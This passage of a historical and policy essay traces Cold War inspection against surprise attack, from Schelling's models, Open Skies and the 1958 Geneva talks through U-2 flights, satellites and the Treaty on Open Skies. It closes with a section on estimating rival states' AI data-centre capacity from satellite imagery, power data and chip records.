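| Inspection reveals targets but gives no warning | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |

Without inspection, this government strikes once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. Warning raises the threshold to 67 per cent, because bombers can take off before the bombs fall and waiting becomes less dangerous. If the inspectors also report where the enemy's bases are, a first strike destroys more of the weapons that would have retaliated, and the government's loss from striking first falls from 40 to 20. The threshold then drops to 33 per cent, lower than with no inspection, which illustrates the Soviet complaint of 1955 that inspection would reveal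 targets. If the inspectors find the targets but miss the preparations for an attack, the threshold is 20 per cent.

Inspection makes this government less ready to strike only if it reduces W by a larger proportion than it reduces S. Here warning cut W by 40 per cent, so the threshold would return to its original level if S also fell by 40 per cent, to 24. Nobody could have put reliable figures on W or S in 1955, so people who agreed on the logic could still disagree about whether the flights were safe.

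Schelling gave a more general version of this rule in a footnote. It compares the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from waiting by mistake. With no inspection, a government that attacks an enemy who meant no harm needlessly loses 40. If it waits and the enemy attacks, it loses 60 more than it would have by striking first. It should therefore wait as long as the odds of an attack are lower than 40 to 60, which is again a probability of 0.40.

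### How one side's fear feeds the other's

The example leaves out what the enemy's own inspectors learn. Once they know where this government's bases are, an attack on it will do more damage, and W might rise from 60 back to 90. With S at 20, the threshold would then be 0.22. The example also assumes that a government decides whether to start a nuclear war by multiplying possible losses by their probabilities. A real government might refuse to start such a war whatever the odds, or might have a better response to a warning than attacking or doing nothing.

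More seriously, the example treats the chance of being attacked as a fixed number, although it depends on an enemy who is making the same calculation. Suppose two governments each have a threshold of 0.33 for striking first, each puts the chance of attack at 0.30, and each knows the other's estimate. Both wait. Then a false report raises one government's estimate by five percentage points, to 0.35, and it becomes ready to strike. Its enemy knows this, so it is almost certain that an attack is coming and tries to strike first, which starts a war.

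Schelling built this interaction into his own model. In it, each side values peace at 1, a simultaneous attack at 0, a successful surprise attack at h, and being the victim of one at −h. Each side also has a known probability, P, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. Both sides hold back as long as P is below 1 − h for each of them. If h is 0.5, the limit is also 0.5. A 20 per cent risk on each side does not lead either to attack deliberately, because both can see that it gives neither a good reason to do so. If the risk is 80 per cent on each side, both attack at once, although both would do slightly better if they waited.

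He had started from the intuition that mutual fear multiplies a small danger step by step, but this did not happen between calculating players who knew the risks. Either both chose to attack or neither did, and a high enough risk on one side was enough to make both attack, however harmless the other side was.

The same model gives a good reason to let an enemy look. If a surprise attack by either side would succeed only half the time, h counts for half as much and the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each side can then tolerate a more dangerous enemy. Schelling concluded that a government might gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a lock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot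 do business.

Fear can still grow step by step when governments depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew that demands less evidence before it sounds the alarm is less likely to miss a real attack, but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. A frightened government will usually accept more false alarms, and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy sees the greater danger and does the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly, but the agreement would be very hard to check. An inspector could examine the radars, but as Schelling pointed out, the danger also depends on how long a commander will wait to be sure, and aerial photographs cannot show that.

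### What Schelling expected from inspection

Schelling thought Open Skies had introduced a good idea. Governments want to keep most secrets from an enemy, but a government that is not planning an attack has an interest in letting the enemy see that it isn't. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), he complained that officials still listed measures against surprise attack under disarmament, when the measures were meant to improve deterrence. In 1961 he and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies.

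This theory came too late to explain the diplomatic change of 1955. The 1960 essay appeared in *Arms Control*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Its editor, Gerald Holton, wrote that nobody could have assembled such a collection even a year earlier. The diplomacy seems to have helped shape the theory, since Schelling gave official interest in surprise attack much of the credit for changing how people thought about arms control.

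But he had little faith in inspection on its own. Hydrogen bombs had reduced the number of aircraft an attacker needed, missiles would cut the time between the first preparations and the explosions, and inspectors would have to follow submarines across the oceans. He called studying photographs for signs that forces were gathering "simply obsolete". Inspectors would have to watch the forces continuously and report anything suspicious within hours, and eventually within minutes, without causing too many false alarms. He saw no assurance that anyone could do this. It might be more practical to limit where each side could put its aircraft and missiles, so that inspectors had fewer places to watch.

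Close observation could also make the weapons easier to destroy. As missiles became more accurate, concrete would no longer protect bombers or other missiles, and their safety would depend on moving and hiding. An enemy who kept them under constant observation would know where to aim and when they were out of action. Hurricane winds had once immobilised a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force, and Schelling thought it mattered a great deal whether an enemy knew only that such things happened or knew that one was happening now. He also imagined a severe epidemic among the personnel of either side's strategic forces, and thought it much better that neither side know too much about the other's temporary weaknesses.

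Even good warning might not help much. A government that responds by attacking first has started a war if the warning was false. It can put its bombers in the air instead, but after some hours the crews are tired and fuel is running out. An enemy who was waiting for this can then strike, so the government may feel it has to attack before its planes land. Schelling proposed preparing a form of alert that could last, and using the few days gained for emergency negotiations with the other side. This is sensible but optimistic, since the two governments would have only those few days to agree on measures they had been unable to settle for years.

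Schelling was more hopeful about inspection as a way for a government to prove its innocence. A government planning an attack will hide the evidence, but one that has frightened its enemy by accident wants the enemy to know the truth. He quoted a warning from Gromyko that a meteor or electronic interference on a Soviet radar screen might send Soviet bombers towards the United States, where American bombers would take off to meet them. To turn both forces back, each government would have to show the other that its own planes were leaving. Bombers could deliberately fly in view of the other side's radar, which would detect them much more easily than attackers trying to avoid it. He also suggested giving the inspectors of a nuclear test ban better communications and more mobility than they needed, so that they could carry evidence between the two governments in a crisis.

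### The experts' conference of 1958

The American government had heard a similar judgment on inspection before it sent experts to Geneva to discuss surprise attack. In the summer of 1958 it asked a group of officials, officers and scientists to prepare for the talks. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, chaired the group, which included Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's U-2 programme. General LeMay, who had said in 1955 that he could surprise Russia no matter how many planes flew over his bases, was also a member. They signed as individuals, without committing their agencies.

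The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) concluded in August that observation and reporting alone could not greatly reduce the threat of a massive surprise attack. A panel of scientists under Killian had told the group that even unlimited inspection "would not have decisive value". Inspections were unlikely to begin before late 1960, and by then missiles would give very little warning and signs of Soviet intentions would be harder to read. The group thought limits on the size, position or readiness of forces would work better, because they could make an attack less rewarding even if it came as a surprise. It also wanted the United States to make its retaliatory forces less vulnerable, with or without a treaty.

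The group did find some uses for inspection. After an unexplained nuclear explosion, a government with inspectors in the other country would be less likely to order an immediate counterattack. Inspectors might give warning of a conventional invasion, and they would teach Americans a lot about the Soviet Union. The group saw strong signs that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced exchange of access, as the Soviet government had long suspected. But it also listed the risk that a treaty would make Americans and their allies careless about their defences.

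It told the government that the talks were unlikely to deal effectively with surprise attack unless they went beyond inspection, and that Soviet proposals put more weight on limiting arms. Washington still defined the subject as the "technical aspects" of safeguards, which it had generally taken to mean inspection.

Before the conference, Gromyko (1958) set out the Soviet position in a memorandum sent to the General Assembly with *Letter Dated 18 September 1958 from the Chairman of the Delegation*. The memorandum repeated earlier Soviet offers to allow flights over part of Europe, and over the Soviet Far East in return for flights over the western United States. It proposed control posts in the eastern United States, in the countries of both alliances and, within the Soviet Union, only along the western frontier. Aerial inspection of the whole of both countries would have to wait for the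 final stage of disarmament. The memorandum rejected an Arctic zone on the grounds that the zone covered only one part of the Soviet frontier. It also called for governments to renounce the use of nuclear weapons, keep them out of other countries and make Central Europe a nuclear-free zone.

The conference ran in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December. Ten countries took part, with the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania on the other. The organisers hoped to repeat the success of that summer's Geneva meeting on detecting nuclear tests, where experts had made progress by keeping to technical questions. Wohlstetter was one of the American advisers.

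The Western experts submitted papers that listed the weapons an attacker might use, compared ways of observing them, and outlined inspection systems for long-range aircraft, missiles and ground forces. The Soviet experts wanted to discuss inspection together with cuts and restrictions on forces, especially in Europe. The State Department summary reports that the Soviet experts resisted inspection of Soviet military sites, and that the Western side ended the talks convinced that the Soviet side would never discuss observation alone. The experts could not agree on a common agenda, because whether to discuss limits was a political question.

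The American working group had privately given advice on the value of inspection by itself that was closer to the Soviet position than to the American one. But the Soviet experts refused to discuss their long-range missiles, the weapons most likely to make a surprise attack succeed. A ban on nuclear weapons in Central Europe would have done little about those missiles.

Kistiakowsky became more worried about inspection as the conference went on. Afterwards, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he told the president that the system the West had been recommending would reveal where American striking forces were, how ready they were and how well protected. If the system failed to give warning, he said, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal, especially once it had ballistic missiles and supersonic aircraft. He saw no way to monitor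 submarines that carried missiles.

He said the scientists and officers in his group had come to believe that the only fruitful course was to combine inspection with limits on arms. The United States would then not depend on "split-second warning", because its inspectors would have plenty of time to see whether the Soviet Union had reduced its forces to the agreed level and kept them there. He suggested limits on the number of missiles, aircraft in the air at once, and submarines on patrol. The record of the meeting shows that he wanted inspection and limits together, although in the later State Department summary he recommends nuclear disarmament instead of inspection. His proposal was a broader version of the limits on delivery vehicles that Dulles had proposed in 1956.

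His own reasoning cast doubt on some of these limits. If nobody could monitor missile submarines, nobody could verify a limit on how many were on patrol. A cap on aircraft in the air would make a large bomber attack harder to launch, but it would also keep more bombers on the ground, where missiles could destroy them. A cap on missiles was probably the most useful of the three, but the working group had warned that inspectors could check one only with unrestricted access on the ground and from the air, so both countries would still have had to reveal a great deal.

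Eisenhower answered that, apart from his 1955 proposal, he had never been committed to inspection against surprise attack, and that in 1955 the weapons to watch had been aircraft. He recognised the difficulties but asked what policy would be better, since he saw little hope in a world of all-out military build-up and secrecy. He hoped an inspection system for nuclear tests might lead to others. He also thought aerial inspection would still be useful, because a country planning a massive attack would have to prepare troops to occupy the ruins, and aircraft could see those troops.

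This last point was weak, because a government that strikes first out of fear does not need to occupy anything and may not wait for its army. Wohlstetter had already criticised Western writers who hoped that days of visible troop movements would come before a Soviet attack, calling such plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies".

By early 1960 the idea of a stable balance had reached official advice on arms control. Charles Coolidge, who led a joint study for the State and Defense Departments, recommended that the United States make its retaliatory force highly invulnerable and refuse to negotiate limits on its strategic nuclear weapons until it had done so. He supported inspection against surprise attack only in a European zone, where it might warn NATO of a ground attack. Defence Secretary Gates replied in *Letter From Gates to Herter* that his department was already taking all practicable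 steps to protect its forces. Hardening missile sites and sending missiles to sea required no Soviet consent and gave away no information, so for the time being they were a more attractive way than inspection to prevent surprise attack.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Kistiakowsky's worry applies to treaties that limit weapons as well as to inspection alone. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory around it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arming is expensive, and two rivals who both arm often end up about where they began, so they ought to be able to agree to arm less and save the money, but they have seldom done so. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. A state will not limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is complying, but the rival will not reveal so much that it becomes easier to attack. This is the transparency-security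 trade-off. If the observer needs more information than the other state can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both would like one.

Their evidence comes from Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. They estimate that these contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they are not a random sample, and in each of them the governments also had other reasons to distrust an agreement.

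The theory fits part of the story of the 1950s very well. Soviet leaders said that aerial photographs would help American bombers find their targets, and three years later Kistiakowsky had the same fear about Soviet missiles. Both may have been sincere. The theory fits Washington's refusals less well. American officials declined to stop testing nuclear weapons or to consider giving them up partly because they relied on them to offset the Soviet army, and they would have had that reason to refuse even if inspection had revealed nothing. Trachtenberg's account, in which the administration did not much want an agreement, explains these refusals better. A government can also cite the danger of inspection when it really objects to the proposed arms limit, and outsiders will have trouble telling which objection is the real one.

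Schelling's work suggests another qualification to the theory, which treats exposure mainly as harmful to the state being observed. A state may benefit if its enemy can see that its forces are well protected and that it has no plan to attack. How much it can safely reveal depends on how its weapons are protected. A state loses little by revealing the location of a missile under thick concrete, until an enemy's missiles become accurate enough to destroy it. A submarine is safe only while nobody can find it, so a state might let inspectors count its submarines in port but could never let them follow one to sea.

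## What observation achieved later: spy planes, satellites and the 1992 treaty

The Soviet Union never allowed Eisenhower's inspection flights, but in 1956 the United States began photographing Soviet territory without permission from U-2 spy planes. These flights ended after a Soviet missile shot one down in 1960, and satellites took their place. Neither government had agreed to the other's satellites, but both came to tolerate them, and in 1972 they promised not to interfere with them. In 1992, the United States, Russia and 22 other countries finally signed a treaty that let them photograph each other from aircraft. These methods differed considerably in how much they reassured each side and how much they helped limit weapons.

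### The U-2, 1956 to 1960

While Open Skies was still under discussion, Eisenhower said he would give it one try, and "if they don't accept it, we'll fly the U-2". He evidently meant to get the photographs whether or not the Soviets agreed. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1998) quote the remark in *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974*, the agency's own history of the plane, and argue that he made the proposal because he wanted to avoid secret flights. That explanation is probably too simple, since the idea reached him from Rockefeller's panel.

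The Air Force tried balloons first. In early 1956 it released 516 camera balloons, hoping the wind would carry them across the Soviet Union and China. It recovered 46 cameras, 34 of which had taken useful pictures. The Soviet government displayed captured equipment in Moscow, and Eisenhower ended the project because he thought the photographs were not worth the irritation.

The U-2 flew at about 70,000 feet, beyond the reach of Soviet fighters, and the CIA told Eisenhower that Soviet radar probably could not track it. The first flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, photographed the Leningrad shipyards. A second passed over Moscow the next day. After five flights in a week, the Soviet government sent a protest note with details of the first two routes, and Eisenhower stopped the programme. He told Allen Dulles that if another country made such flights over the United States, "the reaction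 would be drastic".

He later allowed more flights, in short bursts separated by long gaps. Pedlow and Welzenbach and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* both count 24 that went deep into Soviet territory between July 1956 and May 1960. The CIA's *Idealist Mission History* gives a total of 26: five in 1956, 16 in 1957, one each in 1958 and 1959, and three in 1960. That total may include shallower flights. Altogether the pilots photographed about 15 per cent of the Soviet Union.

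The first aim of the flights was to find bombers. At a 1955 air show, Western observers had reported more than 30 of the new Soviet heavy jet bomber, the Bison, but they had seen the same ten aircraft circling round. By 1956 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had almost 100, and it wanted more B-52s to close this "bomber gap". The July flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, though the bombers might have been at other bases. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, this evidence let the White House refuse the extra B-52s. The argument within the government lasted longer than they suggest. In November 1957 the official American estimate was still that the Soviet Union would have 150 to 250 heavy bombers by the following year, and CIA analysts did not argue for lower figures until 1958.

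The "missile gap" was harder to settle. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate to the Geneva conference on surprise attack announced that his country's intercontinental missiles were in mass production. In fact the programme had stalled, and the Soviets launched no intercontinental missiles from their test range at Tyuratam between May 1958 and February 1959. The CIA correctly guessed that they were having trouble, but the Air Force thought they had stopped testing because the missile was ready. In February 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many intercontinental missiles as the United States in the early 1960s.

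Analysts thought the Soviet missile was too large to deploy away from a railway, so the U-2 pilots followed the railway lines. They found no missile sites outside the test range. Early in 1960 the Air Force still believed there might be 100 missiles, and nobody could prove it wrong because the U-2s had not photographed most of the country.

The flights also helped the United States target the Soviet Union, as Khrushchev had said aerial photography would. Most American information about Soviet targets had dated from the Second World War or soon after. The U-2's photographs identified many new targets, fixed their exact positions and helped planners route bombers around Soviet air defences, which Pedlow and Welzenbach count among the aircraft's greatest contributions. Soviet leaders got no photographs in exchange. In Schelling's terms, the flights made an American first strike more likely to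 succeed and gave Moscow another reason to fear one. But Allen Dulles wrote in May 1960 that the photographs had shown when Soviet threats were only talk, so Washington could act in a crisis without much fear of war. An American government that expected no attack was also less likely to launch one, so the flights probably had a mixed effect on stability.

Eisenhower understood the political risk better than the CIA did. He was due to meet Khrushchev, Macmillan and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, in Paris in May 1960. In February he told his intelligence advisers that his reputation for honesty was his greatest asset for the summit, and that a captured plane on show in Moscow would ruin it. In March, Air Force experts warned that the newest Soviet anti-aircraft missile had a high probability of hitting a U-2 at 70,000 feet if its crew had enough notice. Soviet radar tracked the flight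 of 9 April from an early stage, but the Soviet government did not protest. The president's science adviser later described this as practically an invitation to repeat the flight. Eisenhower allowed one more, no later than 1 May.

On that day a missile exploded just behind Francis Gary Powers's plane near Sverdlovsk. He was on his way to photograph railways in the north, where analysts suspected the Soviet Union was building its first missile base away from the test range. American officials assumed he was dead and said a weather plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev let them repeat the story for several days before revealing that Powers was alive and had admitted spying. Four years earlier, James Killian and another scientist, Edwin Land, had suggested that if the Soviets brought down a U-2, the government should simply say it was guarding against surprise attack, but the CIA had not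 followed their advice.

Eisenhower took responsibility for the flights on 11 May. When the summit opened on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped but refused to apologise. The meeting collapsed, and his planned visit to the Soviet Union never took place. The leaders had intended to discuss Berlin and a nuclear test ban, though nobody knows whether they would have agreed on either.

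Pedlow and Welzenbach judge that the U-2 was still good for relations on balance, because without it Eisenhower could hardly have resisted demands for many more bombers and missiles. As CIA historians they had some reason to be generous, but their argument is convincing for Eisenhower's presidency. It is less convincing for the years afterwards, because the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s although it had known since 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind.

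### How governments came to accept satellites

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. It passed over the United States and most other countries without permission, and their governments did not object. The CIA's *Draft Number Two* (1957), a letter drafted six weeks later for Eisenhower to send to Bulganin, proposed a rule based on this precedent. A country's sovereignty would reach only as high as its defending aircraft could fly, much as governments had once claimed the sea as far as a coastal gun could fire. The United States would therefore accept Soviet satellites, even if they carried cameras. It would also begin its own inspection flights above the reach of Soviet fighters, and it planned to test an inspection satellite in 1959 and offer the results to a UN arms control agency.

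The letter did not become American policy. Its rule was suspiciously convenient for the United States, which owned the U-2, and by the same reasoning the plane would have lost its protection once Soviet missiles could reach it. But the argument about satellites was strong. Unlike an aircraft, which can turn back at a frontier, a satellite in most useful orbits passes over many countries as the Earth turns beneath it. A government that banned foreign satellites from passing overhead would have had trouble justifying its own satellites' passes over other countries.

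In August 1960, less than four months after Powers's flight, an American satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 missions together. Using more of these photographs, American intelligence estimated in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The estimate largely ended the belief within the government that there was a missile gap.

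Moscow did not accept this at once. In 1962 it proposed at the United Nations that states ban spying from satellites, but it had begun flying its own photographic satellites that year and dropped the demand in 1963. Neither side could easily shoot down the other's satellites, and an attack on one would have invited an attack in return. It also helped that the United States said very little about its satellites and that they carried no pilots whom Khrushchev could put on trial.

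### The 1972 agreements

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons and on defences against them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles for five years and limited those on submarines.

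Both texts protected "national technical means of verification". The phrase covered satellites, though neither text used that word, as well as radars and other equipment that a state could use without entering the other's territory. Each government could use these means to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things in ways that would make checking harder. The promise not to hide things did not require either government to change its existing construction practices.

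The agreements protected satellite observation for checking limits, but the same cameras could still find targets, and nobody could tell from a satellite's orbit how its owner would use the film. Both governments accepted this partly because the danger had become smaller. By 1972 each had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines at sea, so photographs of its airfields no longer put most of its retaliatory forces at risk.

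The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. A missile silo takes many months to build and stays where it is, so analysts could count silos and notice new ones, but they could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The interim agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile, which greatly increased the number of warheads during the 1970s. The agreement also left out warheads because the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology and had been reluctant to give it up. In 1970 it had offered a ban that required inspectors on Soviet soil, a condition Moscow was almost certain to refuse.

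Satellites detected the most serious violation of the missile defence treaty. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, so that they could not help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty, and then dismantled it. The case supported Charles Wilson's worry of 1956 about how to respond to a violation, because the photographs revealed the problem quickly but it took six years of argument and a change of Soviet leadership to put it right.

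The early photographic satellites were of little use against the surprise attack Eisenhower worried about. They dropped their film in capsules, so days or weeks could pass before an analyst saw it, and a bomber photographed on the ground might have taken off by then. As Kistiakowsky had expected, the delay mattered much less for checking a limit on silos. The satellites probably contributed most to stability by making worst-case guesses about secret building programmes harder to sustain.

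### The Treaty on Open Skies

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, and NATO and Warsaw Pact members began negotiating in Ottawa in February 1990. Twenty-four countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It took effect on 1 January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights and could make the same number itself. The quota was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus combined. Flights could cover all of a country's territory. The observing team had to give notice and agree its route with the host, which could restrict the flight for air safety but not to protect military secrets. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft.

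The cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. *Open Skies*, a 1996 guide from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the aircraft could also carry radar for use at night or in cloud and, after the first three years, infrared scanners that could detect running engines through thin camouflage. Any member could get copies of the pictures for the cost of reproducing them.

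These rules addressed some of the Soviet complaints of 1955. Every government knew what the cameras could record and, unlike under Eisenhower's plan, could see the same images, including those of its own territory. Sharing helped the smaller members most, because few of them had satellites. The United States already had better pictures from its own satellites.

But the host country had at least 72 hours' notice of each flight. FAS describes an automatic system that the Pentagon built to warn American sites along the route, and advises sites to cover anything they want to hide or move it indoors. A government preparing a small surprise attack could have done the same. An armoured division would have been much harder to hide, so the flights were better suited to Europe's fear of a land invasion than to the American fear of a nuclear strike.

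Members made 67 flights in the first year and more than 1,500 by 2020, but some flew more than others. In 2005 Russia and Belarus asked for only two flights over the United States, although they were entitled to far more.

The treaty broke down over access. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and near the parts of Georgia that Russian forces controlled. In September 2019 Russia also refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over a military exercise. Russia made its own accusations, including that Turkey had blocked a flight near Syria in 2016. President Donald Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, added that Moscow appeared to be using the photographs to target infrastructure in America and Europe, which was much the same accusation Soviet spokesmen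 had made about the American air force in 1955.

The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020, over the objections of Ukraine, which feared losing sight of Russian troop movements. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would leave too, citing the American departure and the remaining members' failure to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington. The Biden administration declined to rejoin, and Russia formally left that December.

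Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine. American intelligence had watched the troops gather, largely by satellite, and Washington had publicly warned that an attack was coming. The warning helped Ukraine and its supporters prepare but did not stop the invasion. Being seen may calm a government that would attack only out of fear, but Russia had decided to attack anyway.

The treaty remains in force in 2026, with 32 members. Twenty-eight of them belong to NATO, and the others are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Apart from a few pairs such as Greece and Turkey, the countries that can still photograph each other under the treaty mostly have little reason to fear attack from one another.

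### Whether observation came before limits

The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from above for 16 years when the two governments signed their first limits on long-range weapons. This was loosely the order Eisenhower had wanted, with observation before arms limits, although the Soviet Union never consented to observation in the way he had asked.

The long wait suggests that observation did not bring about the limits by itself. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of missiles, so it could accept a freeze without staying behind. It could not have in the 1950s, and better photographs would not have changed that. Observation also did not replace limits, since each country built most of its long-range missiles while the other was watching.

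The 1972 limits depended on satellites, because neither government would have trusted the other to count its own silos and Moscow still refused to admit inspectors. It finally accepted them on a large scale in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which required both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles. In 1990 the members of the two alliances agreed to limit their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe and to let inspectors check. The Treaty on Open Skies followed in 1992. Moscow therefore agreed to aerial inspection of its whole territory only once real disarmament was under way, roughly the order Molotov had demanded in November 1955.

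Observation that needs no one's consent depends less on arms limits. The United States and Russia still fly observation satellites, although the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, along with its promise not to interfere with each other's satellites.

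## What one state could see of another's AI training and deployment

Satellites that photograph missile silos can also photograph data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models. A government worried about a rival's AI would want to know where the data centres are, what computing goes on in them, what the models can do, and how people use them, including the developer's own staff. It can locate the buildings from orbit, but the rest happens inside them, and outsiders can learn little about it without the other side's help.

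| Evidence | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres stand, their rough size, and when they start work | In use now |
| Power data | A site's capacity, and perhaps whether it is training a model | Capacity estimates in use; detection of training still experimental |
| Chip records | How many chips an owner has, and of what type | Estimates from sales in use; no international register |
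| On-site evaluators | What a model can do under test | Testing is common; no system that rivals would trust |
| Incident reports | Failures that a developer noticed and disclosed | Easy to start, hard to check |
| Usage records | How much customers use a model | Companies keep them for billing; little developed as a check |

### Finding and measuring data centres

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a database of the largest AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts start with news, building permits and company statements, then buy satellite pictures. They look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The cooling matters most because the electricity chips use turns into heat. The analysts use the number and size of the fans to estimate the site's IT power, the electrical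 capacity available to its computing equipment. About 80 per cent of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

They can also judge whether a site is working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May cars were parked outside and the fans were turning, which leaves coloured smears in a satellite image. Epoch therefore counted the building as operational. It estimated the whole site's power at 184 megawatts (MW), then cut the figure to 170 MW on 6 November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

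A data centre's power is only a rough guide to its computing capacity. Horinger has about 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity. The Huawei chips at Horinger do less work per watt than the Nvidia chips in Memphis. Satellite images cannot show which chips a building contains, so Epoch infers this from company statements and purchase records.

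Pictures are particularly good for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with announcements by Khazna, an Emirati company building a data centre in Ajman. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site. Because the permit set a number, photographs from an aeroplane could reveal a breach, and by April 2025 they showed 35 turbines. After local complaints xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

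Unannounced sites are much harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centres from imagery alone, because the buildings can look too generic. Electricity records are ambiguous too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but that smelters, paper mills and large hospitals have similar loads. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but says the true share could be between 30 and 78 per cent.

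Most of the sites Epoch tracks are in the United States, partly because of Epoch's priorities and partly because American local governments put many permits online. If Washington and Beijing exchanged data-centre locations, outsiders would therefore probably learn more about China than about the United States, much as they would have learned more about the Soviet Union from the flights proposed in 1955. The real imbalance may be smaller, because neither government's secret intelligence is public.

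### What Colossus 2 could compute

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the largest working AI data centre, with about 946 MW of IT power. By November a site at New Carlisle used by Anthropic and Amazon had passed it, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

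That power gives an estimate of how many operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a training run, the site can perform. Suppose each chip, with its share of the other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts and can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The site can then power about 676,000 chips. If they run at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

Those assumptions suit an older chip, Nvidia's H100, working with 16-bit numbers. Colossus 2 uses newer chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on a stock-market filing by SpaceX that gives the number of processors in each phase of construction. The results differ considerably:

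| | Simple assumptions | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | About 2.15 kW |
| Number of chips | 676,000 | About 440,000 |
| Operations per second, per chip | 10¹⁵ | About 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total in 90 days at 40 per cent | 2 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁷ |

The site has fewer chips than the simple calculation implies, but each does about five times as much computation. The speed Epoch gives is for 8-bit numbers, which it believes most of the largest training runs now use. With 16-bit numbers, the total would be roughly half as large, about 3.4 × 10²⁷. So the first answer was too low by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3.

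Neither total is a physical ceiling. The same chips running at full speed for 90 days would perform 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations, though no real training run would achieve this, and a 180-day run would double any of these figures. The power estimate is also uncertain. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the total between 5 and 10 × 10²⁷, although the filing probably makes Colossus 2 one of the better-known sites.

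Suppose two states agreed that no training run would exceed 10²⁷ operations, as a stand-in for a limit on what AI systems can do. On Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 could reach that limit in 13 days. A rival who knew only the site's size would know that its owner could break the limit that quickly, but not whether it had. Horinger would need about six months, so the rival could be fairly sure that no run using Horinger alone had exceeded the limit in any three-month period. Like the U-2 photographs, this knowledge would be useful because it rules out some of the worst guesses.

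An observer cannot tell from the estimate what the chips were doing. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes programming software, all use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once. The three companies could spend 90 days on one enormous training run, on twenty smaller ones or on answering customers' questions, and the building would look the same from above. Even an observer who knew that all 7 × 10²⁷ operations had gone into one model could not tell from that number whether the model could find flaws in banking software or help someone make a pathogen. Those abilities depend heavily on the data and the training methods.

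### Telling training from other work

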